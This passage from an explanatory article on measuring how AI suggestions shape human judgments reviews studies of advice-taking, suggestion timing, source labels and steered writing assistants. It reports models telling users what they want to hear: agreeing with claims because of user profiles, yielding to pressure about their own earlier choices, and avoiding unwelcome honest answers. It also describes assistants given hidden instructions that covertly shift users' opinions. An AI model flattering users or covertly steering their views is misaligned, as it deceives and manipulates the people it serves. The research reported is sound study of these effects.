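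With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 30% of the time. The memory profiles added 45 percentage points, and the full conversations added 12. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations added 25 points and the profiles made no significant difference. Neither changed GPT 5.1's answers significantly. The results vary so much between models that researchers have to test the one they are using.

Jain and colleagues also gave the models unrelated conversations with no details about the user. These alone added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the apparent effect of knowing the user may come from the longer prompt. A study that compares the baselines should include filler text of the same length.

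Another useful control is to give the model the wrong person's profile. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for fictional users. They measured how often a model agreed with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Adding the matching user's profile raised this rate by 6.97 points on average, while adding another user's profile made little difference. The models were therefore responding to the fit between the profile and the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the users were synthetic, these figures don't show how often this happens with real users.

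Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that agreement isn't always a failure, since a model should respect a genuine preference. If a resident's profile says that she loves gardening, recommending the garden may be good advice, but the agreement still makes the model's influence harder to measure.

Suppose the city's assistant has picked up each resident's leanings from earlier chats and always recommends the option that the resident already favours. It suggests the playground to 600 residents and the garden to 400, and everyone votes as they would have alone. All 1,000 residents agree with their suggestion. The organisers have only the baseline with no user context, in which the model picks the playground 90% of the time. If the residents and the model had answered independently, they would have matched

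0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

of the time. The organisers might credit the model with the other 42 points of agreement, although it didn't change a single vote. The influence ran from the residents to the model. The 85.5% forecast would fail as well, because it assumes that each resident has the same 90% chance of seeing the playground suggestion. The actual vote would be 60%.

A log of hidden suggestions would reveal the mistake. If the assistant also generated personalised suggestions for residents who weren't shown one, those suggestions would match these residents' votes 100% of the time too.

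Influence in this direction also occurs in real conversations. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either discuss a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a fixed statement, and measured the positions of both sides before and after. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's position shifted towards the person's. Someone who saw only how close the final positions were could have mistaken this for persuasion by the chatbot. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant increased the shifts on both sides.

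### What happens when the user objects

A person can also change the model's answer within a single message. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, which also reports a related experiment on people, had fifteen models compare 200 pairs of chatbot responses and explain which was better. Each model then received one of three follow-up messages:

- **Calm misattribution:** the message treated the rejected response as the model's choice and asked for more detail.
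- **Pressure:** the user called the rejected response much better and told the model to reconsider.
- **Control:** the message had the same wording as the calm misattribution but named the response that the model had actually chosen.

Nine models accepted the misattribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1–33.0%. Under pressure, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. The other two were excluded because a coding error had mixed misattribution into their pressure condition.

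The nine near-perfect results don't necessarily mean those models' choices were stable. The first answer was still in the conversation, so a model could check the user's claim against it. When Wu had the models state their first choice without giving reasons, acceptance of the misattribution rose significantly in four of the fifteen, including DeepSeek-R1, where it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models stayed near-perfect, which Wu attributes to rereading the original responses. Models were also more likely to accept a misattribution when their first preference was weak, which is a concern for studies of close calls.

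A model that switches to the user's choice on a question of taste may be responding reasonably or merely complying, and the pressure condition can't distinguish the two. Either way, once a resident has told the model that she wants the garden, its next suggestion is poor evidence of what it would have suggested on its own. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the model's suggestion before the person gives an opinion.

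### What "the model's preference" can mean

If the model's answer changes with the user and the order of the options, the model may not have a preference at all. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a choice which flips when the options are reordered or relabelled is a response to surface form rather than a preference. By that standard, the 90% in the vote would count as a preference only if it held in both orders.

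Other studies have found considerable stability in models' preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models consistently avoided tedious work, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models also tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, so even a stable preference can be about how the user will react. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models can make coherent economic choices, but it treats whether irrelevant features affect those choices as a separate question.

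Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, help explain how both sets of findings can be right. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, either by asking the bare question or by making the choice part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. When the models ranked 50 outcomes, from nuclear war to winning money, the order stayed much the same overall across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks. In a separate test on countries, changing the task significantly changed one model's choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. A playground and a garden are similar goods, so the model's choice between them is probably one of the less stable ones.

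Trhlik and colleagues also found that the bare question often gave unusual results compared with the other framings. They conclude that "no context" is itself a context, so the baseline with no user information isn't a neutral view of the model's real preference. The model may not have a single preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model's repeated choices can mix several rankings. Repeating the same two-option question can't show whether the 90–10 split comes from one ranking with random error or from two rankings that the model uses at different rates.

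Researchers can study joint judgments without settling this question. They need to measure how often a given version of the model suggests each option, with a given prompt and given information about the user. "The model prefers the playground" means that it suggested the playground in 90 out of 100 answers under one such set of conditions. If the city's assistant stores profiles of its users, the organisers would have to measure the rate again with those profiles included.

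## Hiding or delaying the model's suggestion

The residents in the playground vote read the suggestion before they answered. The organisers could have asked each resident for an answer before showing the suggestion. They could also have kept the suggestion hidden throughout and used a rule to combine the resident's answer with the model's. The choice determines which answers the organisers can analyse, and it can also change how residents answer.

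### Four possible orders

| Order | What a resident does | What the organisers record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestion first | Reads the suggestion, studies the map and photographs, then answers | One joint answer |
| Suggestion alongside | Sees the suggestion and the material on one page, then answers | One joint answer |
| Own answer first | Studies the material, answers, reads the suggestion, then keeps or changes the answer | A first answer and a joint answer |
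| Independent answers | Studies the material and answers without ever seeing the suggestion | A human answer, a model answer and the result of a rule |

The first two orders don't measure what a particular resident would have chosen alone, so they need a separate group that sees no suggestion. Their results may also differ from each other, because a resident who has already read a case for the garden may study the photographs mainly for signs of sunlight. Researchers can also vary timing around an experience, as Adomavicius and colleagues did when they showed people a recommender system's rating either before or after they viewed the item.

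A study can ask each resident for an answer before showing the model's suggestion and another afterward. Researchers often treat the first answer as H, the answer the resident would give alone, but it can differ from H, so this design may not solve the baseline problem.

When the person and the model answer independently, neither influences the other. However, the person never answers after seeing the model's suggestion, so there is no joint judgment in the usual sense, and the outcome depends on the rule for combining the two answers.

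### The weight of advice

Psychologists call the own-answer-first order a judge-advisor design. The "judge" is whoever makes the decision, and the "advisor" is a person or a machine that recommends an answer. The design works best when answers lie on a scale, because researchers can then calculate the weight of advice. Suppose the city asks what percentage of the lot should become a playground, and a resident moves from 40 to 60 after the model suggests 80. Her weight is

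(final − first) / (advice − first) = (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means that the resident kept the first answer, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the advice.

Some researchers use the raw movement instead, which is 20 points here. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) had 167 people predict school grades, see an AI's prediction and update their own. They treat the size of the shift as a measure of trust. The raw shift needs no division, but it doesn't account for how far the advice was from the first estimate. A move from 40 to 60 is complete adoption if the advice was 60, but only a third of the way if it was 100. Calling the shift "trust" is also an assumption. A resident might distrust the model and still change her estimate because its message reminded her of the school next door.

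The weight of advice is undefined if the resident's first answer matches the model's suggestion of 80, because the denominator is zero. If her first answer is 78 and she ends at 84, the weight is 6 / 2 = 3, although she moved only 6 points on a 100-point scale.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) deals with this in two ways. One summary leaves out rounds in which the advice was less than 5 units from the first answer and cuts off every weight below 0 or above 1. The study also reports what happens under other cut-offs, which is good practice because there is no natural place to draw the line. Its other method fits a single weight w to all rounds by minimising

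Σ [final − first − w × (advice − first)]²

Without limits on w, this fit averages the individual weights, counting each round in proportion to the squared gap between the first answer and the advice. For the resident with a gap of 40 and a weight of 0.5 and the resident with a gap of 2 and a weight of 3, the plain average is 1.75, which would suggest that people typically overshot the advice. The fitted weight is (40² × 0.5 + 2² × 3) / (40² + 2²) ≈ 0.51.

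Neither method measures how the model affected people who agreed with it from the start. They are excluded from the first calculation and contribute nothing to the second. This group can be large, so researchers should describe the result as people's response to disagreement, not as the model's overall influence.

Cutting weights off at 0 and 1 also discards real behaviour. A resident who moves from 40 to 90 after advice of 80 has a weight of 1.25, which is cut to 1, as if she had adopted the advice exactly. One who moves from 40 to 30 has a weight of −0.25, which is raised to 0, as if she had ignored the advice. Either response can make sense when the judgment is a preference. The suggestion may raise a consideration that matters more to the resident than it did in the model's argument, or it may make her realise how much she dislikes the idea.

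The cut-off can even create a false effect. Suppose the advice is 40 points above every resident's first answer and all of them ignore it. On the second try, half happen to move up by 10 points and half move down by 10. Their weights are 0.25 and −0.25, which average zero. The cut-off changes the −0.25 to 0, which raises the average to 0.125. Researchers can detect this by calculating the same weights for a repeat group that saw no advice, using the suggestions they hid from it.

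### Averages that hide two kinds of people

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every resident moved halfway to the model's suggestion, or that half ignored it and half adopted it completely. A city that wants to know how many residents changed their minds needs to distinguish these cases.

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou et al., 2022), participants used a slider to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit post or a person's income bracket. They then saw advice and answered again. Only 34.0–54.5% of responses moved by more than the width of the slider's knob, depending on the task and on whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore describe advice-taking as two steps, in which people first decide whether to use the advice and then how far to move.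 A study can capture both steps by reporting the share of people who moved and the spread of weights they gave the advice.

Some people seem to ignore advice because they have little room left on the slider. Someone already at 97% can't move much further when the advice agrees. Vodrahalli and colleagues also allowed weights up to 5 in size to capture people who ended up more confident than the advice.

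With a two-option question, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and it is undefined for participants whose first answer matched the advice. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed the model's advice only when it differed from the participant's first decision. Showing matching advice seemed redundant because ten students in a pre-study had never changed a decision that the advice matched. But participants learned that advice appeared only when the model disagreed, so they could infer from a blank screen that it agreed, and the trials without advice therefore can't serve as a no-model condition.

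### Hiding the source instead of the suggestion

A study can also show the suggestion but hide its source. Comparing responses to labeled and unlabeled versions shows how much the AI label adds to the effect of the text. Answers to the unlabeled version can't substitute for H, because a resident who reads an unlabeled case for the playground has still read the model's argument.

Vodrahalli and colleagues randomly assigned people to see advice labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. Both groups saw the same advice, which came from the average answers of about 50 people who had worked unaided. In three of the four tasks, participants changed their responses about 6 percentage points more often with the AI label, but in the sarcasm task they did so about 6 points less often. The direction of the effect matched participants' beliefs about whether an AI or an average person would do better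 at the task.

Among the responses that changed, the researchers found no significant difference between the labels in the size of the change. This comparison is weaker than the first because, although the study randomised the labels, participants chose whether to change their responses. Those who did so under one label may therefore differ from those who did so under the other.

The label made a larger difference for Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw a partner's answer and could change their own. With an AI partner, people changed 32.7% of their answers when the AI differed and 0.3% when it agreed. Further groups of 50 saw answers with a true or false label. These are the rates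 of change when the partner disagreed:

| Who produced the partner's answers | Participants believed it was an AI | Participants believed it was a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| People | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The AI label almost doubled the rate for answers that came from an AI and nearly tripled it for answers that came from people. When participants believed the source was an AI, the true source changed the rate by less than a point. A study that conceals the source could therefore badly underestimate how people respond to an assistant they know is an AI.

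A third comparison shows that agreement also has an effect. In a supplementary experiment, participants who had no partner changed 4.0% of their answers when given the chance, compared with 0.3% for participants whose AI partner agreed with them. Seeing agreement apparently made people less likely to change their answers. Researchers who show advice only when it differs from the participant's answer cannot measure this effect.

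The face, painting and sarcasm tasks all have right answers, and the labels probably had their effect by changing people's beliefs about competence. It is less clear what an AI would be better at on a question of taste. Some residents might give its opinion less weight because it will never use the playground. Leaving the label blank also differs from giving a false one, because people who see no source will guess, and many may guess correctly that a model wrote the text.

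### When people stick to their first answer

In the fictional vote, 90% of residents chose the playground after the model's suggestion, whether or not they had already answered once. Real people may be more reluctant to reverse an answer they have put on record. If asking for a first answer had reduced the final share to 80%, the change from first to final answer would have been 20 points instead of 30.

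In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight entered a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the output and could then revise it.

In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when the radiologists saw its output from the start and on 89% when they answered first (one-sided p = 0.04). Agreement was high partly because most findings are absent from most X-rays. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked very little would still match it most of the time. The flagged findings are more informative. Radiologists reported 71% of these when they saw the flags immediately and 65% when they answered first (p = 0.07,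 below the study's threshold of 0.1 but above the usual 0.05).

The radiologists who answered first changed just 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. Those 70 were about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI initially disagreed. Such a low rate may reflect reluctance to revise or good reasons to overrule the AI, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. Fogliato and colleagues list several psychological reasons for reluctance, including the effort of reopening a finished case and the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes.

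The 6-point difference on flagged findings also has two possible causes. Recording an answer may have committed the radiologists to it, or studying the X-ray before seeing the flags may have helped them form their own view. To separate these causes, a third group could study the X-ray for just as long before seeing the flags, but record nothing. If its final answers resembled those of the radiologists who had recorded a diagnosis, the time spent studying the X-ray first would be the more likely explanation.

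The evidence for an order effect is modest. Only 19 of the 24 selected radiologists finished, and Fogliato and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier studies, one of which detected no difference between the orders. The effect also seemed smaller for critical findings. For findings that didn't need immediate care, radiologists reported 76% of the AI's flags when they saw them from the start and 65% when they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing their main results, so it needs confirming. If it holds for preferences, asking residents before showing them the model's suggestion would make the most difference for those who don't much care what happens to the lot.

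The study measured accuracy, and order made little difference to it. Radiologists got 91% of diagnoses right with the AI's output alongside and 90% with it delayed, while the AI alone got 94%. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored about 93%. Overall accuracy was therefore a poor measure of the effect of order, even though the study had an answer key.

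People may also answer carelessly at first if they know they can revise their answer. To counter this, Vodrahalli and colleagues paid a bonus based on answers given both before and after the advice. Preferences can't be scored for accuracy, but the city could announce that it will count either the first or the final vote, chosen at random, so that residents have a reason to take both seriously.

### When first answers drift

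The face experiment shows a second way a first answer can stop being a human-only baseline. Glickman and Sharot had trained the AI on slightly biased human answers, and it classified about 65% of the sets of faces as more sad, when exactly half were. Participants first judged 150 sets alone, then 300 with the AI, answering each of those 300 themselves before they saw the AI's answer to it.

| When participants gave the first answer | Share they called "more sad" |
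| --- | --- |
| Alone, before meeting the AI | 49.9% |
| First block with the AI | 50.7% |
| Last block with the AI | 61.4% |

Participants' first answers moved by more than 11 points, even though they never saw the AI's judgment of a set before giving their own. They had learned its bias from the earlier sets. Practice or fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because participants with a human partner showed no significant change (50.6% alone and 51.5% with the partner).

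Wang and Baiocchi call this carry-over skilling, and delaying the suggestion on each question doesn't prevent it. Researchers need to collect initial answers before participants have any contact with the model, and preferably include a parallel group that answers the same number of questions without it. A study that asks each person only one question avoids the problem.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar drift when they hid the AI's answer for longer. In this experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a field of dots was moving to the right. They then decided how much weight the joint answer should give to their own estimate and to the algorithm's, and only afterwards saw what the algorithm had estimated. If a participant gave their own estimate a weight of w, the joint answer was

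w × (participant's estimate) + (1 − w) × (algorithm's estimate)

One algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average. People's own estimates were 2.7 points too high when they worked with it, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone. In a follow-up in which 50 people saw only this algorithm, their own estimates were 5.0 points too high.

Preference studies could usefully ask residents to say how much the model's view should count before they see it. A resident who does this can't be reacting to the content, so the weight she gives reflects what she thinks of the source. Comparing that weight with how far her view shifts after she reads the suggestion would show whether the content persuaded her more or less than she expected.

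Glickman and Sharot came closest to studying a judgment without an answer key in an experiment where 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Between choices, some of them saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Their choices shifted towards White men, while the choices of people who saw abstract patterns did not. Nobody received a suggestion about any of the faces they were judging. The task involved a social judgment rather than a preference, but the mechanism doesn't seem to require a right answer.

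### Delay in longer tasks

When the judgment is a written text, people can consult a model at many points, and researchers vary when it becomes available. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own.

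People who started alone produced ideas that were less similar to GPT-4's (0.648 against 0.899). They also wrote more ideas on average (5.6 against 3.9), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.063). Their sense of ownership was higher (5.0 against 4.0 on a 7-point scale). The paper's t statistic for similarity (4.778) looks like a misprint, because the means and standard deviations imply about 2.9, which fits the reported p of 0.006.

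The similarity result is less informative than it seems. Late users had to come up with at least three ideas before GPT-4 was available, so they could not have copied those ideas from it. Their lower score may partly reflect this requirement rather than a change in how they think. The score also depends on how many suggestions a person received. For each idea, Qin and colleagues calculated its similarity to every suggestion the person had received, treated these similarities as a vector, and used the vector's length as the score. This length grows with the number of suggestions. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each of four suggestions scores √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6, and one with the same similarity to each of nine scores 0.9. People who ask for more suggestions can therefore get a higher score without borrowing more.

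Even with a better score, some similarity would be coincidental, because many people would link poor sleep to heart disease without help. The researchers could have estimated how much by comparing people's unaided ideas with GPT-4's suggestions on the same topic, which those people never saw.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) added time pressure in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Their 393 participants played members of a city council and wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. A GPT-4o chatbot was available in the first third of that time, throughout, in the last third or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of whether a source was trustworthy.

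| Chatbot access | Mean essay score, 10 minutes | Mean essay score, 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The ranking reverses between the two columns, and there is strong evidence that the timing of access interacts with the time available (p < 0.001). With 10 minutes, the two groups with access from the start scored significantly higher than the group with late access, but not significantly higher than the group with no access. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. The data therefore show that the effect of timing depends on the time available, but they don't establish that early access harms essays written with 30 minutes available.

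A delay can also leave people too little time to use the model's help. In the 10-minute condition, people with late access had the chatbot for little more than three minutes, and 38% of them reported that they often couldn't use it effectively. If a preference study reveals its suggestion just before time runs out, a small effect may mean only that people didn't finish reading it.

The council's decision is close to a preference, since reasonable people could accept or reject the offer. However, the essay score measures the quality of the argument, not which side the writer took. To study influence on the decision, researchers would compare how many people accepted the offer under each timing. Zhi and colleagues did save each essay just before late access began, which gives a record of the first answer and shows changes that the final essay alone would not. Among the 48 people with late access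 and 30 minutes, eight had argued only against the offer and then added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour that the chatbot had also given.

### Independent answers combined by a rule

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative to giving people AI advice. A person and an AI answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie.

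The researchers took ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and misleading headlines, and calculated what the rule would have produced from answers that people had given unaided. In all ten datasets, the rule's decisions were more accurate than those of people who received AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. However, the rule required a second person in 22–49% of cases.

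Most of the gain came from how each method handled disagreement. When the AI was right and the person had first answered wrongly, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while a second person working independently reached the same answer as the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, showing the advice worked better: people kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases, while the second person sided against the AI in only 47%. The rule did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

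The contrast between 34% and 71% is consistent with people sticking to a recorded answer, but it could also arise because someone who has just got a case wrong finds the wrong answer more convincing than a randomly chosen colleague would.

All of these results concern accuracy. The tie-breaker helps because a second person is likely to catch a mistake. If one resident wants a garden and another wants a playground, neither has made a mistake for the other's vote to correct.

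The rule would also give the model power over the playground vote without any persuasion. Suppose the city settles each ballot this way, residents choose the playground 60% of the time, and the model suggests it 90% of the time. The resident and the model both choose the playground in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of cases. They disagree in 42%, and the second resident then picks the playground in 60% of those, which adds 25.2 percentage points for a total of 79.2%.

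The playground's share is 19 points above the human-only baseline, even though no resident has seen a suggestion that could change their preference. Some of that increase would occur without the model, since a majority of three residents would choose the playground 64.8% of the time. The remaining 14.4 points come from giving the third vote to the model instead of a resident. Because the independent answers are recorded, the organisers can recalculate the result under any other rule, including one that leaves the model out, but they can't tell how residents would have responded to its suggestion.

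## Changing the suggestion to see whether the answer follows

Researchers can find out how residents respond to a suggestion by randomizing which option it recommends and keeping everything else about it the same. If the residents' answers then differ depending on which option was recommended, the recommendation caused the difference.

The experimenter has to choose the suggestion at random because an ordinary assistant may fit its suggestion to the user. If a coin toss determines the suggestion, a resident's wishes can't affect it.

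### The content effect in the vote

In the playground vote, 90% of residents chose the playground after reading the case for it, and 45% chose it after reading the case for the garden. The content effect is 90% − 45% = 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 41 to 49. Both groups read a message from an AI and had the same chance to reconsider, so neither can explain the gap.

The organisers still need the group that saw no suggestion. Its 60% shows that the playground suggestion raised the vote by 30 points and the garden suggestion lowered it by 15. With another baseline, the same 45 points would mean something quite different:

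| Share choosing the playground with no suggestion | Effect of the playground suggestion | Effect of the garden suggestion | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | +30 points | −15 points | 45 points |
| 45% | +45 points | 0 points | 45 points |
| 95% | −5 points | −50 points | 45 points |

If 45% of residents would choose the playground without a suggestion, the garden suggestion has no effect. If 95% would, both suggestions reduce the playground's votes, even the one that recommends it. The content effect also doesn't show how many residents would follow a suggestion, because that number depends on the mix of response types.

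When the suggestion is a paragraph of text, the two messages should have the same length, tone and number of reasons, or the 45 points will partly reflect better writing on one side. With only one message per side, the result may also be specific to those two messages. The city could prepare 20 messages for each option, assign residents to them at random, and calculate an interval that allows for differences between messages as well as between people.

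### Ratings of films, television and jokes

A film rating has no correct answer, but researchers can compare it with the same person's earlier rating. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) did this in *Is seeing believing?* using a recommender system, software that predicts how much each user will like an item. Users re-rated films they had already rated. When the screen showed no prediction, their new ratings were highly consistent with the old ones. When it showed a "prediction" that the researchers had set one point above or below the old rating, the new ratings tended to move in that direction.

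These users were remembering films they had seen some time before, so the number may have filled a gap in their memory. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues instead asked people to rate something they had just watched for the first time. This workshop paper reports three experiments, and they later published the work in a journal as *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013).

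In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Most of them saw a prediction of their own rating, which the researchers had set at 1.5 or 4.5. Some saw it before the episode and others afterwards, just before rating. The researchers attributed the prediction either to "our recommender system" or to an early test version whose predictions were tentative. A control group of 29 saw no prediction.

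| When the prediction appeared | Description of the system | Mean rating after a 1.5 | Mean rating after a 4.5 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the episode | Strong | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | Strong | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode | Weak | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |
| No prediction | – | 3.22 | 3.22 | – |

With the strong description, the content effect was clear (p = 0.0003 for both timings together). The predictions differed by 3 points, so ratings moved by roughly 0.2 points for each point of difference. Timing had no detectable effect. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the prediction influenced people while they were choosing a rating, because if it had changed how they experienced the episode, it should have had a larger effect when shown beforehand. That is plausible, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed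 a sizeable difference between the timings.

The low prediction reduced ratings significantly compared with the control group, while the high one didn't raise them significantly. But the low prediction, 1.5, was also further from the control group's mean (1.72 points) than the high one, 4.5 (1.28 points), so this doesn't show that a bad prediction has more influence than a good one. With the strong description and the prediction shown first, ratings moved 26% of the way to the low prediction and 20% of the way to the high one, a difference that could easily be chance.

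Adomavicius and colleagues also conclude that people discount a system they think is unreliable. The workshop figures support this only weakly. The difference was significant with the strong description and not with the weak one, but that doesn't show that the descriptions had different effects. The two differences, 0.70 and 0.25, are 0.45 apart, with a margin of error of about 0.7. (The paper's effect size for the weak description, 0.16 standard deviations, also looks like a mistake, since its own test statistic implies about 0.27.) Comparison with the control group also shows that people who saw a high prediction from the weak system gave slightly lower ratings than people who saw no prediction, though that may be chance too.

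The second experiment replaced the invented numbers with a working recommender system. Each of 197 people rated shows they knew, and the system picked one they hadn't seen, with a predicted rating between 2.5 and 3.5. The screen then showed this prediction unchanged, raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or not at all. Because people watched different shows, the researchers measured "rating drift", the person's rating minus the system's real prediction. It averaged 0.40 after a raised prediction and −0.12 after a lowered one, a difference of 0.52, or about 0.17 per point of change in the displayed prediction. The average was 0.13 with the unchanged prediction and 0.14 with none.

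About half of these participants happened to watch the same comedy. Among them, raised predictions had a significant effect and lowered ones did not, which reverses the pattern from the first experiment. Adomavicius and colleagues attribute this to the particular shows, but it may equally be noise in small groups.

In the third experiment, 61 people first rated 50 jokes. They then rated 40 more, each shown with a predicted rating. The prediction was accurate for 10 of these jokes and up to 1.5 points too high or too low for the other 30. In two of the three sessions, they finished by rating 10 jokes shown without a prediction.

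| Change to the prediction | Mean rating drift |
| --- | --- |
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| None | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | 0.07 |
| +1.0 | 0.28 |
| +1.5 | 0.53 |
| No prediction shown | −0.04 |

On average, ratings moved by 0.35 points for each point of change in the suggestion, and the researchers found no significant departure from a straight line. Using graded changes, rather than a single high and low value, showed that even small changes had some effect and that people still responded to a change of 1.5 points. Participants varied widely, however. The correlation between the change and a participant's rating drift ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, with a mean of 0.37.

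The gap between the upward and downward effects also depends on the comparison. Compared with the accurate predictions, the largest changes raised ratings by 0.73 and lowered them by 0.33. Compared with the jokes with no prediction, they raised ratings by 0.57 and lowered them by 0.49. Neither comparison is perfect, because the jokes without predictions always came last, when people may have been tired of jokes.

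### Writing with a steered assistant

Researchers can also change the suggestions people see while writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two had a GPT-3 autocomplete tool with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

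In the later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. Without the control group, the study would have found only the total difference between the two assistant groups, about 0.4 standard deviations.

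Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues developed this design in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) gives details of both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that placed the question about testing among unrelated ones, to make the purpose harder to guess.

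On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the steered assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The static list had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put its views into their own writing. The comparison supports a slightly weaker claim, because the assistant and list groups also differed in when they read the arguments and how often new ones appeared. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, claimed only that the added information doesn't fully explain the influence, which the design does support.

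The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, which suggests that reading the suggestions may be enough to cause it. But these participants chose not to use the suggestions after seeing them, so the comparison between them and the whole control group is not randomised.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, and people's opinions again moved towards them, while the control group's didn't shift.

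The researchers also warned some participants, before or just after they wrote, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift. About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues used suggestions that leaned in only one direction on each topic, so they measured the presence effect of a slanted assistant rather than a strict content effect. Some of the half-point shift could come from writing with any assistant. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the two assistants in the 2023 experiment moved opinion in opposite directions.

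### Moral advice with and without reasons

A suggestion usually contains both a recommendation and reasons for it, so switching the suggestion from one option to the other changes both. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, varied them separately. They asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read advice from ChatGPT about sacrificing one life to save five. There were eight groups, because the advice was for or against the sacrifice, it came with or without ChatGPT's reasons, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

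| Named source | Reasons given | Share judging it right to push, after advice in favour | Share judging it right to push, after advice against | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The recommendation made a very large difference, but adding reasons to it had no significant effect. Averaged over the two sources, the content effect was about 6 points smaller when the advice included reasons. The margin of error, calculated roughly from the published percentages, is about 9 points either way, so reasons may have added a few points but are unlikely to have added many. Participants did rate the advice as more plausible when it came with reasons, which suggests that people's ratings of how convincing a message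 is are a poor guide to whether it changes their answers.

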